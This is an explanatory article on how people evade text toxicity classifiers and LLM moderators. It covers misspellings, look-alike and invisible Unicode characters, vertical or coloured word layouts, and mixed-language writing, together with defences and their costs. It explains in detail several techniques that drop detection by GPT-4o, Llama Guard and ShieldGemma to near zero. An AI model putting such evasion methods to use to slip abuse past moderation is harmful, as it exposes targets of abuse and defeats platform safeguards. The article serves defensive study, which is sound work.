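# Unanticipated ways of evading text toxicity classifiers, and how defenders can prepare for them

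## How toxicity classifiers work and what counts as evading them

A toxicity classifier scores text for abuse, hate, threats or similar harm. News sites, forums, games and social networks use these classifiers because they receive too many comments for moderators to read. The scores help decide which comments to publish, which to show to a moderator and which to remove, so people who want to post abuse have a reason to look for hurtful wordings that score low. Computer scientists have studied this kind of evasion since at least 2017, but mostly through a few tricks such as misspellings and synonym swaps, and developers have hardened their classifiers mostly against those same tricks. Abusive users also write in look-alike letters, mix languages, phrase threats politely or use words whose meaning only some readers know. A classifier that reliably detects misspelled abuse may still miss abuse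 disguised in these other ways.

### One comment's path through moderation

When a reader types "You are an idiot" under a news article, the site's software usually cleans up the text before scoring it by removing formatting code and extra spaces and converting different encodings of the same character into one. A tokeniser then splits the text into tokens, the units in the model's vocabulary. Common words tend to be single tokens, while rare or misspelt ones are split into several. For example, "pineapple" might be one token and "pinaepple" three or four. The model turns the tokens into numbers, combines them and returns a toxicity score, typically between 0 and 1.

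What happens to a comment after it is scored depends on thresholds that the site's operators choose. Coral's *Toxic Comments*, a 2017 guide to a commenting system for news publishers, explains how the system uses scores from Perspective API, a free service that Google and its unit Jigsaw launched that year. The default threshold is 0.8, and a comment that scores below it appears at once. If a comment scores higher, the writer gets a warning and a chance to change the wording. Coral publishes the new version if it scores below 0.8. Otherwise, it withholds the comment and queues it for a moderator, who sees the score beside the text and accepts or rejects the comment.

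Big platforms combine classifiers with other checks. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy et al., 2026) describes a tiered pipeline in which an automated moderator sorts posts into safe and unsafe, and human moderators review the ambiguous, high-risk or contested ones. Platforms also rely on user reports and lists of banned words, according to *HateDay* (2024), a study of hate speech across one day of Twitter. A text that gets past the classifier can still be removed after a reader reports it, though by then someone has already read it.

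Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the comment is toxic, although Coral's guide calls it a "Toxic Probability Score". Jigsaw scaled Perspective's scores against a collection that was half toxic, unlike any real comment section, and the score tracks neither the severity of a comment nor how far human raters agree about it. A threshold is better thought of as a setting for how much the site wants to flag.

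### Word lists, encoders and LLM moderators

The oldest kind of classifier is a word list. It searches for banned strings of letters and ignores everything else, so it is fast, and anyone can see why it blocked a comment. A crude list that bans "butt" will also block "butter", and any insult that nobody thought to list gets through. Word lists fail on paraphrase, disguised spelling and dialect, according to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026).

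Fine-tuned encoders came next. An encoder is a neural network that represents each token by numbers that depend on the tokens around it. The best-known example is BERT, which Google released in 2018. Developers take an encoder that has already learned general patterns of language and fine-tune it, which means training it further on comments that people have labelled. Because the encoder takes context into account, the classifier can learn to distinguish "kill the lights" from a threat. However, it learns whatever features separate toxic comments from harmless ones in its training data, and those may not be the features that make a comment harmful.

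BERT-type encoders also depend on a fixed vocabulary of tokens. A misspelling replaces a token that appeared in thousands of training insults with fragments that rarely appeared in any. Jigsaw's engineers tried to remove this weakness with a model that takes in raw bytes, the computer codes behind the characters, and learns how to group them. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of this model on English comments in which letters were replaced with readable substitutes, at rates from zero to 50%. The byte-level model beat the three others at every rate above zero, but all four got worse as the rate rose. Fine-tuning on comments with 30% of their letters disguised brought the byte-level model back to full accuracy. The training and the test used the same kind of substitution, so this result is encouraging for disguises that developers already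 have examples of.

An LLM moderator is a large language model that receives a content policy along with the text and judges whether the text breaks the policy. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are examples whose weights anyone can download. A site can change its rules by rewriting the policy, without retraining the model. Dan and colleagues report that these models generalise well, but that their confidence is poorly calibrated and their judgements fit some cultures better than others. An LLM moderator that works from text receives it as tokens, as an encoder does. Yang and colleagues stress that much of what people see on a page, such as spacing and emphasis, barely registers in tokens.

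### Two conditions for an evasion

Evasion means changing a harmful text so that the classifier passes it but human readers still understand the harm. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) similarly describes altered text that keeps the abusive language of the original but gets a much lower score. An attack fails if readers can no longer recognise the abuse, even if the score drops.

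For the same reason, deleting the insult does not count as evasion. A commenter who gets Coral's warning and takes out the word "idiot" has done what the site wanted. Automated attacks often do the equivalent, because the programs that generate them search for wording that scores low and check only roughly whether the meaning has changed. In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) ran 25 published attack methods against toxicity classifiers and collected 936,742 altered texts. In one, a complaint about "incompetent idiots" running a city had become a remark about "capable geeks", which the classifier was right to pass.

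Human annotators checked a sample of 200 of these texts and judged 88.5% of them still toxic. The rest were not evasions, because they were no longer toxic. About a fifth of the sample did not look like something a person would write. Automatic filtering cut the collection to 264,672 texts and raised the toxic share to 94%. An attack success rate, the share of attempted evasions that pass the classifier, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether anyone checked the texts' meaning. Some newer benchmarks include such a check. *EvoHarmBench* (2026), for example, counts a rewrite as a success only if it stays readable.

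The definition leaves open who the human reader is, and no filter resolves this. Three annotators may see nothing wrong with a phrase that its target clearly understands as toxic.

### The familiar tricks and the 2017 attack on Perspective

Researchers sort text changes into perturbation types, such as typos, synonym swaps and look-alike characters. The types they have tested most fall into two groups. The first changes the letters of a word by adding, dropping, swapping or replacing them, or puts spaces or punctuation inside the word, which breaks up the familiar token. The second replaces the word with a near-synonym from a dictionary or a language model, which leaves the tokens whole but uses one that the classifier associates less strongly with abuse. All 25 methods behind TaeBench use letter changes, word changes or both, so they cover a narrow part of what a person could do to a sentence.

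Hosseini and colleagues made the letter-level tricks famous. On 24 February 2017, shortly after Perspective's launch, they tested it on its public demonstration page, where anyone could type a phrase and see its score. They took nine phrases that the site offered as examples, on climate change, Brexit and the American election, and altered the abusive words by hand. They put a dot between two letters, doubled a letter or swapped two letters, and in one phrase they spaced the letters out. The original phrases scored between 79% and 91%, and the altered ones between 2% and 20%, about the same as harmless phrases. Doubling a letter in "idiot" lowered one sentence's score from 84% to 20%.

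Hosseini and colleagues demonstrated the attack on nine phrases, too few to measure how often it works. They didn't test whether people could still read the altered phrases, although a doubled letter would confuse hardly anyone. Perspective was also somewhat resistant to random misspellings, so an attacker might need several tries. But a change that worked on a word in one phrase tended to work on it in others, and the researchers pointed out that an attacker could keep a dictionary of spellings that pass.

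They also found the opposite error when they inserted "not" before the insults. Toxicity scores stayed between 65% and 84%, even when the sentence denied that someone was an idiot. Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026), in *Not-in-Perspective*, retested Perspective on negated phrases nine years later and found that it still scored them wrongly.

Hosseini and colleagues proposed three defences in 2017 that are still the usual ones, and they acknowledged the drawbacks. Adversarial training means training the classifier on altered texts with their correct labels, but nobody can include every variant of every word. A spell checker in front of the classifier would undo many of the typos, but it risks more false alarms. The site could also suspend users who fail the threshold several times in a row, which, unlike the other two defences, does not depend on knowing what the next trick will look like.

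### What the attacker sees

A threat model specifies what an attacker can change and what they can see of the classifier. Yang and colleagues assume an attacker with an ordinary account who can change only the text of a post. This attacker knows nothing about the model's design or training data and sees only a safe or unsafe label and, in rare cases, a confidence score.

A toxicity score tells an attacker more than whether a post was blocked. Hosseini and colleagues saw a percentage after each attempt, so they could tell that a change that lowered a phrase's score from 90% to 60% was worth pursuing. On most platforms, a user who makes the same change learns only that the post did not go up. This slows the search but doesn't stop it, since an attacker can revise after each block. Coral's warning is meant to help people who regret their wording, but it is equally useful to attackers because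 it tells them an attempt has failed before any moderator is involved. Replies from other users also give attackers evidence that readers understood the message, which the classifier cannot provide.

An unanticipated attack uses a type of change to the text that the defender did not train or test against. Whether an attack is unanticipated depends on the defender and the date. Dots inside words may have surprised Perspective's developers in early 2017, but any competent developer now tests for them, and putting a dot in a new position doesn't make it a new type of change. Writing a word with letters from another alphabet is a new type for a defender who has prepared only for typos, even if others have known about it for years.

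### What errors cost

A defender who fears unknown attacks can lower the classifier's threshold so that it flags more comments, but it will then flag more harmless ones too. For example, a site might receive 1,000,000 comments, of which 20,000 (2%) are toxic. If its classifier catches 90% of the toxic comments (its recall) and flags 1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate), it catches 18,000 toxic comments, misses 2,000, and flags 9,800 harmless ones. About a third of the comments it flags are therefore harmless.

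| Setting | Toxic, caught | Toxic, missed | Harmless, flagged | Toxic share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% toxic, 90% recall, 1% false positives | 18,000 | 2,000 | 9,800 | 65% |
| Lower threshold: 95% recall, 3% false positives | 19,000 | 1,000 | 29,400 | 39% |
| 0.16% toxic, 90% recall, 1% false positives | 1,440 | 160 | 9,984 | 13% |

Lowering a threshold can only add flags, though the rates for the lower threshold are invented. Here the site catches 1,000 more toxic comments but also flags 19,600 more harmless ones, nearly twenty for each extra toxic comment caught. If a moderator needs half a minute per flagged comment, review time grows from about 232 hours to about 403.

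The bottom row uses a figure from *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of Nigerian Twitter, where hate speech made up 0.16% of posts, compared with 31% in the usual English test collections. A classifier that looks precise on such a collection can be wrong about most of the posts it flags on a real platform. Harmless posts there outnumber hateful ones by hundreds to one, so even a small error rate on them can produce more false flags than correct ones.

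Lowering the threshold helps less against evasion than the table suggests. The altered insults of February 2017 scored between 2% and 20%. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (Jiang and Vosoughi, 2020), an audit of Perspective, reports that in August 2017 it scored "I am a man" at 0.20 and "I am a woman" at 0.42. No threshold could have caught all of the insults without also flagging those two sentences. "I am a black woman" scored 0.85, already above Coral's default threshold. Most of the training comments that mentioned such identities were abusive, so the model had learned to treat identity words as signs of abuse. Jigsaw later rebalanced the data, and by 2020 the audit found clear improvement on these examples but similar errors on others. False positives therefore most affect people who are often the targets of abuse.

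Comparisons between products show the same tension. Zhu and colleagues tried their altered texts on several moderation systems of the time. An early version of Llama Guard let through 77% of the toxic texts made from Wikipedia comments, but wrongly flagged only 3.5% of harmless texts altered to provoke false alarms. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit run with GPT-3.5, let through 9% and wrongly flagged 60%. Developers have since replaced both models, but a low attack success rate alone still doesn't show that a system works well, because a system that flags nearly everything will also have a low rate.

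Successful evasion is also hard for moderators to notice, because they see only the comments that are flagged. Suppose that a tenth of the people who post toxic comments on the imaginary site adopt a trick that works nine times in ten. The number of missed comments rises from 2,000 to 3,600, but the number of flags falls only from 27,800 to 26,200. Moderators could mistake that 6% drop for a quiet week.

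### Perspective and its closure

Much of the evidence on evasion concerns Perspective, largely because it was convenient and already widely used rather than because of its quality. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 83 evaluated Perspective itself, and another 140 used it as a measuring tool, for instance to grade the output of language models. It was free and quick, covered 18 languages, and returned a single number that took no expertise to use. Researchers also chose it so that they could compare their results with earlier studies. It suited research on attacks because it was in real use. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports more than 1,000 partners and almost two billion uses a day.

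The service closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool, and offers no direct help with moving to a replacement.

Older results were already difficult to compare because Jigsaw did not always announce when it retrained the model. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored a well-known collection of about 100,000 web texts that Perspective had scored by 2020. In February 2023, 11,676 texts scored above 0.5, down from 21,744, although the texts were unchanged. When they rescored the output of 37 language models on a public leaderboard, one model rose from 35th place to 23rd. An attack that lowers scores by a fixed amount would look more successful against the later version only because more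 texts start out near the threshold. Languages also changed models at different times. The byte-level model went live in December 2021 only for ten newly added languages, while the existing ones initially stayed on older models.

After the closure, nobody can settle such questions by rerunning the test. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which preserves a fixed baseline for those texts. This archive is less useful for research on evasion than for other fields, because evasion researchers need scores for both the original text and the altered one, and the archive has no scores for newly written texts.

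The replacements also have problems. Detoxify, the most widely used open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's public data, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. The model behind OpenAI's moderation service can change while the name stays the same, as happened with Perspective. Researchers can fix the version of an open-weight LLM moderator, but rewording its policy prompt may change the attack success rate on the same texts. Hartmann and colleagues therefore ask researchers who use an LLM as a judge of toxicity to publish its settings and prompts.

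## Look-alike characters, invisible characters and visual layout

People read a comment as shapes on a screen, while a classifier receives it as a sequence of character codes in the order the computer stores them. This makes no difference for ordinary writing, but it matters when two characters look the same but have different codes, when a character has a code but no visible shape, or when the meaning of a text depends on where its words appear on the page. Readers then see much the same message as before, but the classifier gets an input unlike most of its training data.

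### One letter from another alphabet

Unicode, the standard that computers use for text, gives each character of the world's writing systems its own code. The Latin letter "a" has the code 0061. Russian has a letter of the same shape, but it belongs to the Cyrillic alphabet and has the code 0430. Programmers call such look-alikes homoglyphs. A writer who replaces the first "a" in "banana" with the Cyrillic letter changes one code out of six:

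| | b | a | n | a | n | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Latin | 0062 | 0061 | 006E | 0061 | 006E | 0061 |
| One Cyrillic letter | 0062 | **0430** | 006E | 0061 | 006E | 0061 |

If the first "a" in "banana" is replaced with the Cyrillic letter that looks like it, most fonts draw the two words identically. The tokeniser probably splits the altered word into fragments, perhaps "b", the Cyrillic letter and "nana", as it would a misspelling, but the change is harder for a moderator to see than a misspelling. Models that process bytes also receive a different input, because in UTF-8 the Latin letter is one byte and the Cyrillic letter is two.

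In *From Hero to Zéroe*, Eger and Benz (2020) trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to classify toxicity on Jigsaw's toxic comments dataset and compared the effects of ten ways of altering letters. At the highest intensity, look-alikes did the most harm, more than inserted punctuation, which lowered the classifier's score by about 30%. Many of the look-alikes had accents or odd strokes, so readers would have noticed them. Eger and Benz suspected that part of the damage came from truncation, because unfamiliar characters break a text into more tokens and RoBERTa cuts off the end of any text that exceeds its limit. Adversarial training recovered only some of the loss.

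*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports a test on a RoBERTa model that detects AI-written text. When the researchers replaced 5% of the characters, about 15 per text, 13% of the texts got past the detector. When they replaced 20%, 41% got past, and further replacements made no difference. Abuse often depends on one or two words, so an attacker may need to change far fewer characters to fool a toxicity classifier.

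Large language models handle look-alike characters better, but not perfectly. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026), a study of disguised exam questions, reports that popular models recognise many look-alikes and substitute the original character, but fail on some that people read easily.

### Characters that nobody sees

Unicode also contains characters that take up no space on the screen. A zero-width space marks where a line may break, and zero-width joiners control whether neighbouring letters connect. *Fall of Giants* (2021) counts 24 invisible characters that an attacker could insert into a word. The word looks unchanged, but the tokeniser receives two halves separated by an unfamiliar character. In late 2018, the security company Avanan had already found phishing emails that got past Microsoft's Office 365 protection because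 their malicious links contained zero-width characters.

*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) studied attacks that people cannot perceive. According to *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), which used the same techniques against fact-checking systems, these include look-alikes, invisible characters, and control characters that either delete a neighbouring character from the display or change the direction of the text. Direction controls exist because Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, but they also let a writer store letters in one order and display them in another.

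Writers can also add accents using combining marks, which are separate characters that each draw an accent on the letter before them. One letter can take several marks, and the word stays readable if there are only a few. Some marks make no visible difference, such as a dot above an "i" that already has one, but each still adds a code to the character sequence.

### Cleaning the text before scoring it

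A site can undo much of this before the comment reaches the classifier. The usual method is to normalise the Unicode, remove invisible characters and use a table to replace look-alikes.

NFKC, the most useful form of normalisation for moderation, merges different encodings of a character and replaces stylistic variants with the plain character. Circled and full-width letters become ordinary letters, and the joined "fi" of some typefaces becomes an "f" and an "i". NFKC leaves the Cyrillic letter in "banana" alone, because Unicode counts it as a different letter, not a variant. It doesn't remove zero-width characters or surplus accents either. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text, since it erases distinctions that can carry meaning. For example, it turns 2⁵ (32) into 25. Such losses seldom matter for moderation,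 as long as the site normalises only the copy it sends to the classifier and publishes the original.

Removing every invisible character repairs words that a zero-width space has split, but it also corrupts text in languages that need some of these characters. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of a Persian string that means "names of" without a zero-width non-joiner and "a letter" with it. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" and the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka are also misspelled without their invisible characters. A site that deletes them all therefore sends its classifier misspelled versions of Persian, Malayalam and Sinhala words that users spelled correctly.

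The Consortium's alternative is to allow joiners only between types of letter where they normally affect the display. It wrote these rules for identifiers, such as usernames and web addresses, and expects them to take little computing time because joiners are rare. Some disguises still get through. In Tamil, for example, most of the permitted sequences look the same with or without the joiner.

The Unicode Consortium suggests limiting accents and other combining marks by rejecting text that has more than four in a row, or the same one twice in a row. This blocks tall stacks of marks but allows the accents and vowel signs that many languages use. One or two stray marks will usually still pass.

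That leaves the Cyrillic letter, which only the Consortium's table of confusable characters covers. The table maps each character to a prototype. For example, the Cyrillic letter for the "s" sound looks like a Latin "c", so it maps to "c". To compare two strings, a program separates the accents from the letters in each string, deletes invisible characters, replaces every remaining character with its prototype and separates the accents again. The Consortium calls the result a skeleton, and two strings with the same skeleton are confusable. "Paypal" and a copy with Cyrillic letters have the same skeleton. A fuller version first puts the characters in the order they appear on screen, which handles direction controls but takes longer to compute.

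The Consortium designed skeletons for comparing names and says that programs should "definitely not" use them as normalised text. A moderation system that feeds them to a classifier does this, and it can distort ordinary comments. The table replaces the digit 1 with a small "l", so "11 tickets" becomes "ll tickets". It turns оса, the Russian for "wasp", into the Latin letters "oca". In many other Russian words only some letters have Latin look-alikes, so an innocent comment reaches the classifier in a mix of two alphabets. A classifier that handles Russian well may therefore handle the converted text badly.

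The table treats two characters as alike if both resemble a third, even when they don't resemble each other. The developer paultendo, in *confusable detection without nfkc*, quotes the author of a library for checking identifiers, who calls the table "extremely buggy" and needed at least seven exceptions for basic Latin characters and twelve for Greek. The table and NFKC can also give different results. NFKC turns the long "s" of old printing into "s", but the table maps it to "f", which it resembles. A developer who applies the table and NFKC in the wrong order will turn some words into others.

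A site can limit the damage by applying the table only to words that mix alphabets. The altered "banana" is then folded, while ordinary Russian words stay intact. Names such as Toys-Я-Us are folded too, but this does little harm. The check misses words written entirely in look-alikes, such as "scope", because Cyrillic has a look-alike for each letter. It also ignores digits, so "circ1e" counts as Latin and isn't folded.

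Flagging every Cyrillic word that could pass for a Latin one would catch the false "scope", but the Consortium cautions that this would also flag many legitimate words. For web addresses, it recommends considering the context: a Cyrillic look-alike of "circle" is natural in an address with a Russian ending but suspicious in one that ends in ".com". A moderation system could likewise treat a single Cyrillic word in an English comment as suspicious, though this risks false alarms for bilingual writers.

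An English-only site can apply all of these steps with little loss. A multilingual site needs different rules for different languages, so it must first identify the language of text that may be disguised. Some languages also need separate tests. In Chinese, for example, writers can disguise a word by altering the form of its characters, and *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) is a benchmark for that language.

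### Words arranged on the page

Character repairs do nothing against a text whose letters are all ordinary but whose arrangement carries the message. Someone might write one word of a harmless sentence downwards:

```
bring  c  today
       a
       k
       e
```

A person reads "bring cake today", but the computer stores "bring c today" followed by "a", "k" and "e" on separate lines, so "cake" appears nowhere in the sequence.

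*VertAttack* (Rusert, 2024) automated this trick. The program deleted each word of a text in turn to find the one the classifier relied on most, wrote that word vertically, and repeated the process until the classification changed. Three classifiers of the time recognised 77% to 78% of 260 offensive tweets as offensive before the attack, and none recognised more than about 1% afterwards. When Rusert used one classifier to alter the tweets and tested them on another, the second recognised between 13% and 28%, so an attacker would not have needed access to the site's own model.

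Rusert checked readability with film reviews. Crowdworkers, who received no hint to read vertically, identified the reviewer's opinion in 77 of 100 altered reviews and in 81 of the originals. But many websites remove extra spaces and line breaks, which scrambles a vertical word for people as well.

Rusert's defences worked only to the extent that they accounted for the layout. Removing extra spaces helped only some classifiers, because the letters of the vertical word remained scattered. A program that reassembled the vertical words restored accuracy on film reviews to between 83% and 88%, close to the original level. When Rusert then filled 30% of the empty spaces with random letters, one classifier's accuracy fell from 84% to 40%, even with the program in use.

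Rusert argues that the version with filler is still readable because at least one of three crowdworkers gave the right answer for 83% of the reviews. This is weak evidence, because the workers had only two answers to choose from, and three people guessing at random would include at least one correct guess 87.5% of the time. The majority was right for only 47% of the reviews. Much of this attack's success against the reversal may not count as evasion as defined here, because readers missed the message too.

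### The 2026 study of human-perceptible attacks

Yang and colleagues designed their attack around human readability. They placed short harmful texts inside harmless reviews of hotels, restaurants, films and products, and used spacing, emphasis and position to make the harmful words stand out. For example, a long, friendly hotel review might have four scattered words, "meet", "me", "at" and "noon", in a different colour. A reader connects the coloured words at once, but the site's software usually strips out colour before scoring, so the classifier receives a hotel review with a few words out of place.

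The researchers first tested which designs people could read. They varied how finely they divided the harmful text, where they placed the pieces and how they emphasised them, which gave 108 combinations. In a first survey, 120 people compared pairs of designs and said which made the harmful content easier to recognise. In a second survey, 250 people viewed examples of the 21 best designs on their phones and typed out any harmful words they found. After the researchers checked these answers by hand, recognition ranged from 72% to 92% across designs and averaged 80%. They kept the ten designs in which at least 80% of participants recognised the harmful content.

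They then tested the attack on thirteen moderation systems, including commercial services, open-weight LLM moderators and general-purpose language models. When an attacker could try up to three designs, detection fell below 1%, with designs that more than 86% of people had recognised. A single attempt was almost as effective. The table compares the attack with three older attack programs, which alter letters or replace words, on six of the systems. The ranges in the second and fourth columns cover five categories of harm, and those in the third column cover the three programs.

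| System | Passed unaltered | Passed after older attacks | Passed after one human-perceptible attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0–11% | 8–10% | 96–98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0–8% | 5–8% | 88–93% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2–25% | 22–23% | 100% |
| Perspective API | 6–38% | 32–33% | 94–99% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 11–39% | 33–34% | 83–88% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 25–55% | 38% | 100% |

The second column suggests that Yang and colleagues are generous in describing the older attacks as moderately successful. On each of these systems, the share of texts that passed after an older attack lies within the range that passed unaltered, so the older attacks may have added very little. The systems may have learned to handle such changes, or the attacks may have been badly matched to these systems, and the study doesn't separate these explanations. Either way, a developer who had tested GPT-4o only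 against letter and word changes would have had good reason to think it robust.

Newer and larger models had no advantage against the layout attack. Yang and colleagues separately tested four open BERT-type toxicity classifiers. These recognised only 60% to 69% of the unaltered texts, fewer than GPT-4o did, but still caught 12% to 16% after three attempts.

Part of the effect comes from the surrounding review rather than the typography. Scattering the harmful words through harmless text without emphasis got about 70% of the texts past Perspective, and the full attack raised this to 99%. However, readers would have more trouble finding the message without emphasis.

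Yang and colleagues also tested other thresholds for Azure's service and Perspective, which return scores. The main tests flagged any text scoring above 0.5. Even the best threshold for each service gave little protection. Any threshold strict enough to help also substantially reduced accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts. The loss of accuracy would be greater on a real site, where most comments are harmless.

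The human recognition rates are closer to an upper limit than to an everyday rate, because participants had been warned that the study concerned harmful language and were asked to look for it. Someone scrolling past a hotel review might notice nothing. To check whether the warning had made people see harm everywhere, the researchers gave 247 other participants the same warning but only harmless texts. These participants reported harm in about 3% of cases, so indiscriminate suspicion doesn't explain the high recognition rates. The researchers also measured recognition for each design in the survey and assumed that it carried over to other texts with that design, rather than having people judge every text that got past a classifier.

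The detection figures are also dated, because the near-total failure was measured on systems from 2024 and 2025. Newer models have since replaced the language models in the study, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Perspective is about to close. The cause of the failure will outlast these systems, because any moderator that receives only the words of a comment lacks the colour and position that show a reader which words belong together.

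### Reading the comment as an image

Defenders can give the classifier what people see by rendering the comment as an image. A model can then classify the pixels directly, or optical character recognition (OCR) can turn the image back into text. In the image, the two versions of "banana" look the same and a zero-width space disappears.

Two experiments outside moderation support this for look-alikes, though neither measured toxicity. *MIXAR* (2026) describes a family of language models that read rendered text. At a substitution rate of 10%, they kept between 54% and 83% of their normal accuracy, compared with 26% to 56% for models that use a tokeniser. *Pixel-TTS* (2026) applies the idea to text-to-speech software. As the share of letters replaced by look-alikes rose from a tenth to all of them, the error rate rose from 5% to 35% for the pixel-based version and from 27% to 120% for the text-based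 version. (The rate can exceed 100% because the software may add words.) The pixel-based version's error rate reached 77% when letters were replaced with digits, which look similar but not identical. Rendering therefore helps most when the substitutes look identical to the originals, and less when human readers also have to guess.

Rendering also takes computing time. *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) renders each word as a separate image, so the work grows with the length of the text. To save time, the system draws every token in its vocabulary in advance and looks up the pictures later. However, separate pictures of words don't record where the words stood on the page. The method suits look-alike characters but would miss a vertical or coloured word.

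Rendering the whole comment as an image preserves the layout, but the model must then read it as a person would. Rusert converted vertical texts into images and ran them through Tesseract, a free OCR program. The classifiers' accuracy on film reviews was then between 36% and 49%, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 53%. Such OCR software is designed for horizontal lines, so it returned the same scattered letters that the attack had produced. A current model that accepts images might do better, but defenders would need to test it on abusive text and count the false alarms.

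*When Vision Fails* (2023) shows that combining marks can also mislead OCR and image-based models, by adding small specks to rendered text that hardly affect a human reader. The researchers propose defences against these marks, so a site that renders comments would still need to clean up the characters first.

### Changing the model or the display

Yang and colleagues conclude that an effective defence currently needs white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals. In an appendix they suggest fine-tuning BERT-type classifiers on texts from their own attack, and building the model so that it classifies a message the same way however the text is arranged. They consider instructions in an LLM moderator's prompt too sensitive to wording to generalise.

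The appendix gives no measurements for these proposals, neither a detection rate for a retrained classifier nor a count of harmless texts that it would wrongly flag. That count matters because people use colour, bold type and unusual spacing for jokes, poems and advertisements. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the work would take specialised engineering that existing products don't support. A site that rents moderation from a vendor has to wait for the vendor to do it.

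Such a site can still publish comments as plain text, without colour, bold type or extra spaces, so that readers lose many of the cues that the classifier never received. Legitimate writers would lose this formatting too, which would matter little under a news article but a lot on a forum for poetry or programming. Plain text also wouldn't stop every evasion. Yang and colleagues estimate that about 80% of people would still recognise the message in a design that survives the removal of all formatting.

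## Mixing languages, scripts and phonetic spellings

A classifier can also misjudge a comment with ordinary letters and layout when the comment is in a language, or a mixture of languages, that the classifier's training data hardly covered. People can use this to hide abuse, but most people who write this way aren't trying to hide anything.

### Three ways of writing

Code-switching means mixing two or more languages in one text. A Tamil speaker might write "konjam matter iruku" ("there's a bit of a problem"), which uses the English noun "matter" in a Tamil sentence. Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* that, strictly, code-switching happens between sentences and code-mixing happens within them. However, researchers often use the terms interchangeably.

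Transliteration means writing a language in another script, such as "spasibo" for the Russian спасибо ("thank you"). The Tamil sentence above is also transliterated, since Tamil has its own script. Sound-alike substitution replaces a word with something that sounds similar. For example, Chinese writers sign off with "88" because it is pronounced "ba ba", which sounds like "bye-bye".

Bhatia and Elswah (2025), in *Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media*, surveyed 147 frequent social media users in India and Sri Lanka and interviewed 17 people, including moderators and content creators. Interviewees said that Tamil speakers use Latin letters mainly because Latin keyboards are widely available and Tamil ones are hard to find. Some people also wrote this way to avoid moderation, or replaced an everyday word with its classical equivalent. Users complained that platforms left abuse in Tamil online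 and also removed legitimate posts. A site that treated mixed language as a sign of evasion would remove even more legitimate posts.

### Why mixed text is hard to classify

Developers have little labelled text to train on. Tamil has more than 80 million speakers but lacks the large, high-quality datasets that reliable models need, and some experts told Bhatia and Elswah that the existing ones favour Indian over Sri Lankan Tamil. Labelled examples of mixed text are even scarcer. More data would not solve the whole problem, according to *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025), which is based on interviews with 22 AI experts working on harmful content in Tamil, Swahili and other low-resource languages. The usual tokenisers and text-cleaning steps suit English and don't account for mixed text.

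A tokeniser that learned its vocabulary mostly from English breaks a romanised Tamil word into fragments, much as it does with a typo. Romanised words also have no standard spelling. Bhatia and Elswah's examples include "irukku" and "iruku" for the same Tamil verb, and the classifier may receive different fragments for each spelling.

If a site tests its toxicity thresholds only on English comments, a threshold that works well on those may still do badly at separating abusive from harmless comments that mix languages. This could happen if unfamiliar words push scores towards the middle of the range.

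### The paired Tamil–English study

Measuring the effect of mixing languages requires the same content in mixed and unmixed form. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) used software to rewrite English posts about identity groups, already labelled hateful or harmless, in a mixture of Tamil and English. They checked 500 of the rewritten posts by hand and discarded about a quarter of all candidates, for reasons such as lost meaning or garbled text. The final test had 3,017 posts, each in English, in Tamil and in the mixture.

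The researchers fine-tuned a multilingual version of BERT on English posts. The model allowed posts that scored below 0.031, flagged those that scored above 0.80 and sent the rest to a human reviewer. The researchers had chosen these thresholds on 738 other English posts and then left them unchanged. They wanted to send as few posts as possible to review while allowing at most 5% of hateful posts and flagging at most 10% of harmless ones.

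| Posts | Sent to review | Harmless posts flagged | Hateful posts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Mixed | 29.7% | 10.4% | 1.1% |
| Tamil only | 63.7% | 6.0% | 0.9% |
| Mixed, with disagreements sent to review | 35.5% | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Mixed, with low-confidence posts sent to review | 41.7% | 3.2% | 1.6% |

Mixing changed the action for 26.5% of the posts, or about 800. It more than doubled the reviewers' work, and the share of harmless posts that were flagged rose by half. But the share of hateful posts allowed fell by almost three quarters. Mixing therefore made the system unstable and too strict, and a person who rewrote a hateful English post this way would usually have had less chance of getting it published automatically.

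The very low threshold for allowing a post probably explains much of this. The classifier allowed only posts it rated almost certainly harmless, and unfamiliar words made that rating less likely. When the hateful posts it had wrongly allowed in English were put into mixed form, 79% went to review and another 12% scored above the flagging threshold. For the same reason, 34% of the harmless posts it had allowed in English also went to review.

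A site without a review stage might have had a different result. Of the hateful posts that the classifier flagged in English, 11.5% fell to 0.80 or below when mixed, and a site that published everything up to that score would have published them. (Scores also moved the other way: 38% of the hateful posts in the review band rose above 0.80.)

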